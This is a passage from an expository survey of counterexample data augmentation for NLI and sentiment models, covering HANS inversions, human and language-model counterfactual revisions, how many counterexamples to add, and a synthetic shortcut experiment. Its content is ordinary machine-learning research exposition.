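The evidence for this is thin. "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" put the senators, the verb and the managers in the same order. A model that had only learned to detect rearranged words would miss the difference, even if it could represent the passive well. It would also make new mistakes on entailed passives, where the order does change, as BERT did. The earlier augmentation by McCoy and colleagues, with about a thousand examples of each HANS construction, did correct the errors on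 passives, which shows that BERT can learn them but not whether it learned them from scratch.

Training on 1,215 passivization examples didn't help either. BERT got only 1% of the non-entailed HANS passives right, fewer than after training on inversion examples. Min and colleagues suspect that the word "by" is a conspicuous marker, so the model may learn to attend to word order only when "by" is present. The direction of the pairs may also matter, since the passivization examples have the passive in the hypothesis, while HANS has it in the premise.

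Inversion alone worked best only on the cases where the overlap heuristic fails. Adding passives helped where the heuristic is right, because the mixed set contained some entailed pairs with high overlap and so didn't push the model towards the same answer every time. With 405 mixed examples, BERT scored 64% where the heuristic fails and 92% where it is right, compared with 71% and 77% for inversion alone. Its accuracy over all of HANS was slightly higher, at 65% against 63%. These differences may partly reflect the smaller number of inversions, since Min and colleagues kept the total size fixed and so used only about half as many.

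### Writing rules that don't give away the label

Kim, Malon and Kadav had tried rules of this kind two years earlier in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018), and planned for both problems, one-sided labels and wrong ones. From the SNLI hypothesis "A woman is using a large umbrella", their program made an entailed passive ("A large umbrella is being used by a woman") and a contradictory reversal ("A woman is being used by a large umbrella"). The entailed example keeps a model from treating every passive as false. To avoid wrong labels, the program skipped verbs like "meet" and "kiss", which usually hold in both directions.

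Swapping the subject and object of a photo caption often produces nonsense, which a model can reject without reading the premise. When Kim and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI data augmented with these reversals, it classified 96% of the reversals correctly, compared with 68% of the original SNLI examples.

They therefore tried swapping people's names instead, since either order is usually plausible. SNLI has few names, so they used FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The claim that Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's became the claim that Lola's was taken from Lois's. A hypothesis-only classifier got only 16% of the swapped claims right. For a third set, which was closer to a template, the program inserted made-up birth and death dates after a name in the premise and wrote a hypothesis about one of the dates. The three labels were equally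 common in this set.

The models were DA and ESIM, which appeared in the HANS tests, and an early pretrained transformer from OpenAI. The table shows percentage accuracy on each new kind of example before and after training with examples of that kind.

| Model | Passive reversals | Name reversals | Birth and death dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1 → 50 | 4 → 14 | 29 → 47 |
| ESIM | 1 → 98 | 3 → 62 | 31 → 97 |
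| Pretrained transformer | 5 → 99 | 0 → 75 | 30 → 99 |

DA failed because it ignores word order, and its score on ordinary passives fell from 83% to 73%. For the other two models, name reversals were the hardest to learn. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing plausibility cue, but the training data also contained only 3,154 name reversals, compared with 39,482 passive reversals, because few claims mention two people in the right positions. The name-reversal test set had just 69 examples, so its scores are rough.

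Min's inverted sentences have the same plausibility problem. In one, for example, a noise makes a carriage. But this can't explain the improvement on HANS, where sentences remain plausible when the subject and object are swapped, as when a judge calls a lawyer instead of the reverse. A model that had only learned to reject nonsense would not improve there. This is a good reason to test on plausible sentences even when the training rule produces implausible ones.

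Kim and colleagues tested only the kinds of examples they had added, so their results provide little evidence about transfer to other kinds. They also found the programs rather complicated to write. Each rule has to change the meaning in a known way, and they expected such rules to become difficult to write for rarer or more complex grammar.

### Templates and full grammars

One way around this difficulty is to have people write part of each example. To study sentences like "I baked him a cake" and sentences with numbers, Rozen and colleagues took suitable premises from MNLI and turned them into templates by replacing at least four phrases in each with blanks. Crowdworkers wrote six fillers for every blank, all of which had to make sense in the original sentence. Combining the fillers gave hundreds of premises per template, and a program then produced the hypotheses. Twenty-eight templates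 yielded 91,000 examples about giving or making something for someone, and thirty yielded 602,000 about numbers.

For the first group, the program made entailed hypotheses by changing the construction ("lend Italy some of their land" became "lend some of their land to Italy") or by leaving out the recipient. It made contradictions by leaving out the thing given, as in a hypothesis that the allies promised to "lend Italy". All the hypotheses overlapped heavily with their premises. BERT trained on MNLI got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right but only 2% of the contradictions. Training on 4,000 added examples raised accuracy on the contradictions to about 90%. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about two points, and by up to 6.5 points with the much larger sets about numbers. These losses came from further training a finished model on the new examples alone. Min's examples were a tiny part of a full MNLI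 training run, which may be why they caused no such loss.

*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) describes a more general kind of rule. Its program parses a sentence into a representation of its syntax and meaning, changes that representation, uses a formal grammar of English to generate sentences that fit the result, and picks the best one. Each of the seven rules covers a different linguistic phenomenon, and the program can apply several to one sentence. The generated sentences are always well-formed according to the grammar, but they may be implausible. The paper uses them for both testing and augmentation.

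### Evidence from newer work

Some work from 2025 and 2026 bears on these results, but it doesn't repeat the inversion experiment on newer models. BERT still has the original problem. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained it normally on MNLI, it got 9.5% on the overlap cases where the heuristic fails. Without adding any examples, they raised this to 54.3% (with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs) using a training method that discourages the model from relearning shortcuts they had already identified. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point. Inversion did better on both measures in 2020, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

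*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tunes LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI, guiding training with a general principle for the task, stated in words, instead of counterexamples. It uses HANS only for evaluation. Accuracy on HANS improved for both models, mainly on the non-entailed examples. This suggests that training on counterexamples isn't the only way to reduce a model's reliance on word overlap.

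The closest thing to a test of Min's idea on a larger model taught the overlap heuristic instead of correcting it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model some sixty times the size of BERT, as an MNLI classifier. They then trained it further on pairs written by another copy of the model. In one condition, they chose the pairs so that every entailed hypothesis used only words from its premise and no other hypothesis did. Accuracy dropped towards zero on the HANS cases where the overlap heuristic fails. So the larger model still adjusted its use of overlap to fit the labels of the overlapping pairs it saw. We can't tell from this how many counterexamples would reduce its reliance on overlap, since the biased sets contained between 18,020 and 73,080 pairs.

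In the same experiment, the generator, itself trained on MNLI, wrote about 1.8 million pairs. Zhang and Pavlick counted only 2,194, or about one in 830, that combined full word overlap with a label other than "entailment", and nobody had checked those labels. The heuristic was right for 92% of all fully overlapping pairs, slightly more often than in MNLI itself. A language model that only imitates its training data will mostly reproduce the gaps in that data, so it needs a deliberate rule for what to change.

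## Having people or language models revise existing examples

Inversion worked as a repair because researchers already knew that BERT relied on word overlap, and because a program can swap a subject and an object without understanding the sentence. Often neither condition holds. Researchers may not know which heuristic a sentiment classifier has learned, and no grammatical rule turns a negative film review into a positive one. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a young man laughing in front of a grill, and the hypothesis is that a man is outside. Changing "grill" to "chair" changes the label from entailment to neutral, but finding that edit requires knowing that grills are usually outdoors.

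The grill edit comes from *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), for which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to change examples just enough to change their correct labels. The edited version is a counterfactually revised example, and the original is its seed example. The editor doesn't need to know the heuristic. Any heuristic that uses only the text the editor left unchanged gives the seed and the revision the same label, and since their correct labels differ, it gets at least one wrong.

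### What the editors did

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed each editor a text, its label and a new target label. They asked the editors to make the new label accurate with a few changes, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary edits.

For sentiment, the seeds were 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive. Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews to keep the work manageable. Two editors revised each seed. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one acceptable revision per seed. Sixty seeds had no acceptable revision, which left 1,707 revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

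For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues used 2,500 pairs from SNLI as seeds. Editors revised each hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels and, in a separate task, did the same with the premise, giving four revisions per seed. Three other workers then checked every label, and the researchers settled disagreements. They kept a seed only if all four of its revisions were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The final training set has 6,664 revised pairs from 1,666 seeds.

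| Seed | Revision | Change of label |
|---|---|---|
| "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", with a rating of 3 out of 10 | "worst" becomes "wildest", and the rating becomes 8 out of 10 | Negative to positive |
| "Students are inside of a lecture hall." / "Students are indoors." | Same premise / "Students are on the soccer field." | Entailment to contradiction |
| "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair." / "There is an elderly woman in a crowd." | "An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair." / Same hypothesis | Entailment to neutral |

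Some of the edits to the reviews were subtler. One editor put scare quotes around "thriller-drama", and another changed the description of a setting from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

In pilot studies, revising a review took about five minutes and revising an NLI sentence took about four. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per label check. The whole project cost $10,778 and produced 11,504 usable revisions across the training, validation and test sets, or about 94 cents per usable revision.

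### How revisions remove a correlation

Suppose the training data consists of two reviews, "A romantic film with a great cast" (positive) and "A horror film with a terrible cast" (negative). An editor changes the first to "A romantic film with a terrible cast" and the second to "A horror film with a great cast". The table counts the positive and negative reviews that contain each word.

| Word | Seeds only: positive / negative | Seeds and revisions: positive / negative |
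|---|---|---|
| romantic | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| horror | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| great | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| terrible | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |

In the seeds, the genre predicts the label as well as the opinion does. With the revisions added, only the opinion predicts it.

The same thing happens with any number of reviews. Suppose a word occurs in *p* positive and *q* negative seeds, and the editors never change it. Each revision keeps the word but has the opposite label, so the combined data has *p* + *q* positive reviews with the word and *p* + *q* negative ones. The positive share of reviews containing the word goes from *p*/(*p* + *q*) to one half, even if nobody noticed that the word was a problem.

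This is roughly what happened with the real reviews. A linear classifier trained on the seeds gave high positive weights to words like "romantic", "lives" and "both", and high negative weights to "horror", "script" and "minutes". When the classifier was trained on the seeds and revisions together, these words no longer predicted the label. Kaushik and colleagues say this is because editors never changed such words, which is slightly too strong. They list "even" as one of these words, but it was among the words editors most often deleted from negative reviews and inserted into positive ones.

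The argument has two limits. The first is that the counts balance only if every seed has a revision. If only a fraction *f* of the seeds have one, the positive share is (*p* + *fq*) / ((1 + *f*)(*p* + *q*)). For a word that starts out in 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, revising 9% of them only lowers the share from 80% to 75%.

The other limit is that the counting treats all unedited words alike, including those relevant to the label. An editor can usually change a review's verdict in several ways. When two editors revised the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed. So an editor can easily leave in place a phrase that another would consider decisive, and the resulting pair then trains the model to give that phrase less weight.

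### Results for film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers. The SVM and naive Bayes models use word counts. The Bi-LSTM is a small network, trained from scratch, that processes the text in both directions, while the ELMo model and BERT start from pretrained networks. Each cell below gives accuracy, in per cent, on original test reviews, then on revised ones.

| Model | 1,700 originals | 1,700 revisions | Both (3,400) | 3,400 originals | 19,000 originals | 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions |
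|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 58.3 / 91.2 | 83.7 / 87.3 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 87.8 / 60.9 | 87.8 / 76.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 85.2 / 48.4 |
| ELMo | 81.9 / 66.7 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 88.3 / 84.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 88.7 / 79.5 |
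| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 | 88.5 / 95.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 | 93.2 / 88.3 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

(For the Bi-LSTM trained on both, the paper's text gives 81.7% on original reviews instead of 81.5%.)

A classifier that used only unedited words would give both versions of a review the same label, so a score of 80% on the originals would become 20% on the revisions. The SVM's 51% therefore suggests that it relied on some of the edited words but also on many unedited ones. BERT lost only five points, and Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining had exposed it to text where the misleading patterns didn't hold.

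They also trained the models on original reviews with the edited passages removed, and tested them on complete reviews. The SVM, naive Bayes and Bi-LSTM models scored between 57.8% and 60.2%, so the remaining text carried some information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

Training on the mixed data instead of the same number of original reviews lowered BERT's score on original reviews by only 1.7 points and the SVM's by 1.4, while the other three models improved. When the training set already had 19,000 original reviews, adding the revisions didn't lower any model's score on original reviews.

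But the benefit also shrank for the simpler models. Naive Bayes scored 91.2% on revised reviews after training on equal numbers of originals and revisions, but 48.4% when revisions made up only about a twelfth of the data. That fits the formula above, since most originals no longer had a matching revision to cancel them out. BERT's score fell only from 95.1% to 93.9%, so word counting doesn't describe well how it learns.

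High scores on revised reviews are also less impressive than they look, because editors following the same instructions wrote both the training and test revisions. BERT could tell an original review from a revised one 77.3% of the time, so revising leaves traces that a model could learn to use. Tests on text from other sources avoid this problem. The next table compares models trained on 3,400 originals with models trained on 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions.

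| Model | Amazon product reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The mixed data gives better results in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons, and the gains are largest for the models that had relied most on the wrong words. This is the paper's strongest result, but other researchers have found only small benefits from hand-written revisions.

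### Results for NLI

The NLI results depend heavily on which sentence the editors revised. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 6,600 revisions of both kinds | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
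| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on 8,300 mixed pairs gave a score ten points higher on revised premises than training on sixty times as many ordinary pairs, but almost five points lower on revised hypotheses. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary pairs, training on the mixed data lowered BERT's score on original SNLI by 4.3 points, a larger drop than on film reviews.

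Revised premises are hard because many SNLI hypotheses reveal their original labels. The editors kept each hypothesis and wrote one premise for each of the two other labels. A model that reads only the hypothesis gives the same answer to both new pairs. If that answer is the original label, it gets both wrong; otherwise, it gets one right. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only model, trained on all of SNLI, scored 69.0% on original pairs, so it should score about (100 − 69)/2 = 15.5% on revised premises, and it scored 15.4%.

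Adding the revisions to the training data removes most of a hypothesis-only model's advantage over always choosing the most common label. The mixed data contains each original hypothesis three times, once with each label. A hypothesis-only model trained on it scored 44.0% on original pairs, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Always choosing the most common label scored 34.7%.

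When the editors turned a hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was still one of the words they inserted most often, as the original SNLI writers had also tended to do. *AutoCAD* (2022) raises this problem as a general objection to revision by hand, since editors who make similar changes may strengthen an existing shortcut or create a new one.

The correct label for a revised example can also be debatable. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) illustrates hand revision with a premise about a man welding in a boom lift bucket, which entails "A man is working". Changing "man" to "woman" in the premise is supposed to produce a contradiction, and changing it to "person" is supposed to produce a neutral pair. The contradiction label is correct only if both sentences describe the same person, which is more a convention of SNLI than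 a fact about English. A model trained on revised examples can therefore learn the dataset's conventions as well as the task.

### Language models as editors

Hand revision is slow, so researchers soon tried to automate it. This is difficult because a program has to find an edit that changes the label, and a person or program then has to check that the label changed.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, used a language model to write the revisions and had people label them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early generative language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user gives the fine-tuned model a sentence and can add a code for the type of change, such as negation or swapping two phrases, and blanks to show where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids", the model might replace "kids" with "no one". Polyjuice discards any edited sentence to which GPT-2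 assigns a much lower probability than the original.

Polyjuice generates edits without information about the task they will be used for, so it can't label them. Crowdworkers labelled the edits and rejected those that weren't fluent. Depending on the task, between 40% and 63% of the edits had the same label as the original. Wu and colleagues kept some of these for training, because a model can also learn from edits that don't change the label.

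A RoBERTa sentiment model trained on 4,000 original sentences and 2,000 Polyjuice edits scored higher than one trained on 6,000 originals by 1.8 and 1.6 points on two sets of Twitter posts and by 3.2 points on Kaushik's revised reviews. The edits made almost no difference on ordinary film reviews or Yelp.

For NLI, randomly chosen edits did no better in a pilot than the same number of ordinary examples. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that seemed worth editing, such as prepositions, and had the program change "His surfboard is beneath him" to "His surfboard is next to him". This helped, but it loses part of the advantage of revision because somebody again has to guess where the model is weak. With 1,574 edits added to 20,000 original pairs, accuracy on Kaushik's revised pairs was 73.6%, compared with 73.8% for the same number of human revisions and 72.8% for additional ordinary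 data. The largest gain over ordinary data was about three points, on a challenge set called DNC.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that very small edits often produce odd sentences. For example, replacing one word with its opposite turned "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game" into "The motorcycle is the good part in the game". Single-word edits have another weakness when several words carry the sentiment. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* that the measured effect of each word is then much smaller, which makes it harder to identify the words that matter.

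Howard and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the sentence:

1. A program picks out the things the sentence is about, such as "motorcycle" and "game", and leaves out the words of praise or blame.
2. One of two versions of GPT-2, fine-tuned only on positive or only on negative text, writes a new sentence with the opposite sentiment. It starts from the first word of the original, or from the longest opening that a classifier rates as neutral.
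3. The search for the most probable sentence penalises any that omits the chosen words.

From the same seed, this produced "The motorcycle is the best part of the film, and it's a game changer." No person or classifier checked the labels before training.

The table compares RoBERTa models trained on 8,173 sentences from film reviews, with and without revisions. Results are averages over 30 runs. The automatic revisions in the table are the ones that start from a neutral opening.

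| Test set | No revisions | Automatic revisions | Human revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb reviews | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Kaushik's revised reviews | 92.1 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 90.3 | 92.3 | 89.7 |
| Twitter | 77.9 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| Yelp | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.9 |
| Amazon | 90.4 | 92.2 | 92.0 |

Automatic revision looks competitive with human revision here, but the SST-2 result deserves some suspicion because Howard and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of GPT-2 on SST-2, including its test sentences. They think the classifier is unlikely to have seen those sentences directly, but the revisions could still have carried over SST-2's style.

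Revisions also helped more when they kept the subject matter of their seeds. Letting GPT-2 write opposite-sentiment sentences without the required words lowered accuracy on every test except original IMDb reviews.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used a larger model, GPT-3, to revise SNLI premises and another model to check the results. They first selected seeds that models find ambiguous. A parser split each premise into phrases, and GPT-3 replaced one phrase at a time with text meant to produce a chosen label. A simple filter removed copied text and obvious giveaways such as added negations. Finally, a strong NLI model, the "teacher", compared the new premise P′ with the old premise P for the hypothesis H and target label l′:

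Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

A large Δ means that the edit greatly increased the probability the teacher assigned to the target label, and Chen and colleagues kept the edits with a large Δ. They then trained RoBERTa-large on several data mixtures. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, from the best of five runs in each of the first three columns and a single run in the last.

| Test set | 100,000 SNLI pairs | With 8,330 pairs from Kaushik | With 65,418 pairs from DISCO | All of SNLI |
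|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI stress tests | 69.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| HANS | 65.8 | 65.5 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| Hard part of MNLI | 78.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| QNLI | 73.4 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 64.5 |

(The added pairs include the seeds. QNLI is an inference dataset made from questions and paragraphs.)

DISCO did better than human revision on all four tests, but it added about eight times as many pairs. Chen and colleagues ran seven robustness tests, including the first two in the table, and the unweighted average rose by 3.0 points with the human data and 5.1 points with DISCO. The advantage of machine revision is that researchers can make many more examples, and these results don't suggest that each one is worth more than a human revision.

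Some of DISCO's gain may also come from the teacher. The teacher was trained on MNLI and two other datasets as well as SNLI, so its choice of examples could pass on knowledge that a model trained only on SNLI would lack. Chen and colleagues didn't compare DISCO with ordinary SNLI pairs relabelled by the same teacher, which would have separated the two effects.

The HANS results cast doubt on the claim that revisions break every heuristic at once. Human revisions didn't help, and DISCO helped less than using all of SNLI. A revision breaks a heuristic only if the edit leaves the heuristic's answer unchanged. Replacing "woman" with "person" in the premise changes the label, but it also reduces the word overlap, so it gives the model no reason to distrust overlap. An edit that helps on HANS would have to rearrange the words and keep all of them. DISCO's first filter may also have hurt, because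 it discarded pairs with excessive overlap, where the counterexamples to that heuristic are found. Someone who already suspects that a model relies on word overlap would do better to use the inversion rule.

Yang and colleagues tried a cheaper approach with two programs. The first uses a copy of the same sentence as both premise and hypothesis, then replaces a noun in one of them using WordNet, a database of word relations. With the premise "The musician is rehearsing for his upcoming concert", changing "musician" in the hypothesis to "person" gives entailment, "guitarist" gives neutral and "cowboy" is supposed to give contradiction, although a musician can also be a cowboy. The second program, based on the language model T5, writes whole new sentences, and a classifier discards those whose target label it gives a probability below 0.9.

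Adding these examples to Kaushik's original training pairs raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises from 41.8% to 46.5%, and on one part of MNLI from 52.1% to 59.5%. Accuracy on the original test pairs also rose by about two points. The human revisions had raised accuracy on revised premises far more, to 64.6%, but in that case the same group of editors had written both the training and the test examples.

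### Label errors, variety and cost

The table compares four of these methods. The third column gives the share of sampled revisions that people judged to have the intended label.

| Method | Who checked labels before training | Intended label | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision (Kaushik) | Other workers and the researchers | 83% (NLI) | 4–5 minutes per revision |
| Polyjuice | Crowdworkers, who assigned the labels | No target label | 36 seconds of labelling per NLI example |
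| NeuroCounterfactuals | Nobody | 40–46% (sentiment) | 75 minutes on 32 GPUs for the whole set |
| DISCO | An NLI model | 83% (NLI) | At least one GPT-3 request per phrase |

The two figures of 83% come from the same check, in which three new annotators labelled a sample of each dataset. People often disagree about NLI labels, so 17% is probably an overestimate of the real mistakes. This may help explain why the human revisions did no better, even though Kaushik and colleagues had already verified them. Human revisions had the intended label more often than DISCO's when changing entailment to contradiction (86% compared with 79%), but less often for the reverse change (82% compared with 92%).

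The low figures for NeuroCounterfactuals are harder to reconcile with its good results. Howard and colleagues counted ungrammatical sentences as failures, so not every failure had the wrong sentiment. They checked only 50 examples per method, and two earlier word-replacement methods did even worse, at 24% and 28%. Still, many labels must have been wrong or unclear. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more varied text rather than from reversing the label, and the experiments can't rule this out.

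Machine revisions seem more varied. Chen and colleagues measured how much each new example's wording overlapped with that of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an overlap of 0.79 for the human revisions and 0.23 for DISCO. The human overlap is high partly because Kaushik had told editors to change as little as possible. Examples with varied wording can still have clues in their hypotheses, as the GPT-4 pairs described earlier showed. DISCO is partly protected against this because it edits only premises, so the same hypothesis can appear with different labels.

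How much effort Polyjuice saves depends on what it is compared with. Wu and colleagues report about 70% less effort than writing revisions by hand, assuming that a person needs two minutes for an NLI revision. With Kaushik's pilot figure of four minutes, the saving would be 85%. But if about half of the edits keep their original label, finding one that changes it takes more than a minute of labelling.

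Newer language models make the writing easier still, because a prompt can give them much the same instructions as Kaushik's. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) asks a model for a minimal edit to the premise that produces a target label while the hypothesis stays fixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that adding revisions in several languages worked noticeably better than adding English ones alone, particularly for languages with less training data, such as Swahili.

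Better writing hasn't removed the need for quality control, though. *Macro* (2026) used Gemma3-12B, an open model about a hundred times the size of BERT, to revise examples from two multilingual topic-classification datasets. Revisions produced by prompting alone lowered accuracy by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on the other. After extra training to favor better revisions, Gemma's output improved accuracy on both. Accuracy was measured on the original test sets, where ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of the possible gain, so the results show whether poor revisions do harm but give little evidence of whether good ones break a heuristic.

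## Deciding how many counterexamples to add

The repairs described so far added from a hundred to tens of thousands of examples. The table lists some of these repairs by number of counterexamples. "Share" is the proportion of examples in the training run that were counterexamples, and the arrows show accuracy (in per cent) without and with the counterexamples.

| Study | Added | Share | Model | Test cases, compared with the added ones | Effect |
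|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 100% | ESIM | Same fixed phrase | Closes over 90% of the gap |
| Min and colleagues | 101 | 0.03% | BERT | Same construction / other overlap constructions | 19 → 53 / 30 → 44 |
| Min and colleagues | 405 | 0.1% | BERT | Same construction / other overlap constructions | 19 → 100 / 30 → 64 |
| Min and colleagues | 1,215 | 0.3% | BERT | Same construction / other overlap constructions | 19 → 100 / 30 → 66 |
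| Kaushik and colleagues | 1,700 | 50% | BERT | Film reviews revised by the same editors | 86 → 95 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | 1,700 | 8% | BERT | Film reviews revised by the same editors | 88 → 94 |
| Rozen and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | BERT | Same kind of rewording | 2 → about 90 |
| McCoy and colleagues | 30,000 | 7% | BERT | Same templates | 4–16 → at least 99 |
| Chen and colleagues | 65,418 | 40% | RoBERTa-large | HANS, which the edits didn't target | 66 → 70 |

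Neither the size of a counterexample set nor its share of the training data predicts its effect well. The largest set in the table produced one of the smallest gains because its test cases were largely unrelated to the edits. A set size from another study is therefore useful only if the heuristic, model, training method and test are all similar.

### Equal shares are not equal doses

Liu's 100 examples and Min's 101 are each about 0.03% of the size of MNLI, but the two studies trained on them differently. Liu and colleagues continued training an already trained model on the 100 examples alone for at least five passes, so every update came from challenge examples. Min and colleagues mixed their examples into MNLI and trained for three passes. If each update used 32 examples, only about one update in 120 would have included a counterexample, alongside 31 ordinary pairs.

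It is also not obvious which pairs to count when calculating the proportion of counterexamples. Most MNLI pairs neither support nor contradict the overlap heuristic, because the hypothesis contains words that the premise lacks. Min's 405 inversions are 0.1% of the training data but about one in seven of the pairs with full overlap, which determine how well the heuristic works in training.

The number of counterexamples needed also depends on what the model has to learn. Liu's models only had to learn to ignore a phrase that never changed, whereas BERT had to use varied sentences to learn that word order can change the label.

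### Why 405 examples do more than balance the data

A natural target would be to add counterexamples until the heuristic is right only half the time. MNLI has 2,158 full-overlap pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so balancing them would take 2,158 − 261 = 1,897 more counterexamples. The next table shows how close Min's inversion sets come to that target, along with BERT's accuracy on the HANS cases where the overlap heuristic fails.

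| Inversions added | Contradicting pairs | Contradicting share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 261 | 11% | 28 |
| 101 | 362 | 14% | 46 |
| 405 | 666 | 24% | 71 |
| 1,215 | 1,476 | 41% | 73 |
| 1,897 | 2,158 | 50% | Not tested |

With 405 examples, overlap still predicts the right label three times out of four, yet 43 of the 45 points of improvement have already appeared. Balance can't explain this, because a model that used only overlap would do best to keep answering "entailment" until more than half of the overlapping pairs were labeled otherwise, and it would get all of these HANS cases wrong. BERT must have started using something else to separate the inversions from the supporting pairs, either syntax or the cruder fact that the words had moved.

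Perhaps BERT treats overlapping pairs with rearranged words as a separate group. We can approximate that group by leaving out every pair whose hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. That leaves 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs, so adding 695 inversions would balance them. The contradicting share rises from 18% to 40% with 405 inversions and to 61% with 1,215. Most of the gain still comes before the balance point, and crossing it adds almost nothing.

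These counts apply only approximately to Min's examples. Some inversions change a verb ending and so don't have full overlap, and some have the wrong label. Min and colleagues also report 297,000 examples in the MNLI training set, while McCoy and colleagues report 392,702, so Min's training data may not have included all of the 2,158 and 261 pairs. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 24% and 50%.

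### A controlled experiment with number sequences

It is hard to study the effect of the number of counterexamples on real datasets, because nobody knows exactly which features a model could use. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, avoided this problem by inventing a task with one shortcut feature and one intended feature. They suspected that counterexamples make a model drop the shortcut without making it adopt the intended feature.

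Each input was a sequence of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the label was 1 or 0. Jha and colleagues ran the experiment with four intended features, each of which determined the label perfectly. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 appeared in the sequence.

| Intended feature | Shortened example with label 1 | Difficulty, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears somewhere | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
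| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

The last column measures extractability. It estimates how many bits are needed to send someone the answers for 200,000 sequences if they already have the sequences and a network that learns from the answers as they arrive. The easier a feature is to learn, the fewer bits the answers need.

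The classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, trained from scratch. Its initial training set had 200,000 sequences. Half contained both features and had the label 1, and half contained neither and had the label 0, so the shortcut worked every time. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample:

- **Shortcut-only:** the sequence contains a 2 but lacks the intended feature, so the label is 0.
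- **Intended-only:** the sequence has the intended feature but no 2, so the label is 1.

They tried every combination of ten amounts of each kind, from 0 to 100,000. With four intended features and about three runs per combination, they trained 1,191 models. The test sequences used numbers that never appeared in training, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising particular pairs.

#### Four accuracies instead of one

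The test set had 10,000 sequences for each combination of features. Reporting the four accuracies separately can show which rule a model follows.

| Rule | Both features | Neither | Shortcut-only | Intended-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Answer 1 whether or not there is a 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Answer 0 whether or not there is a 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
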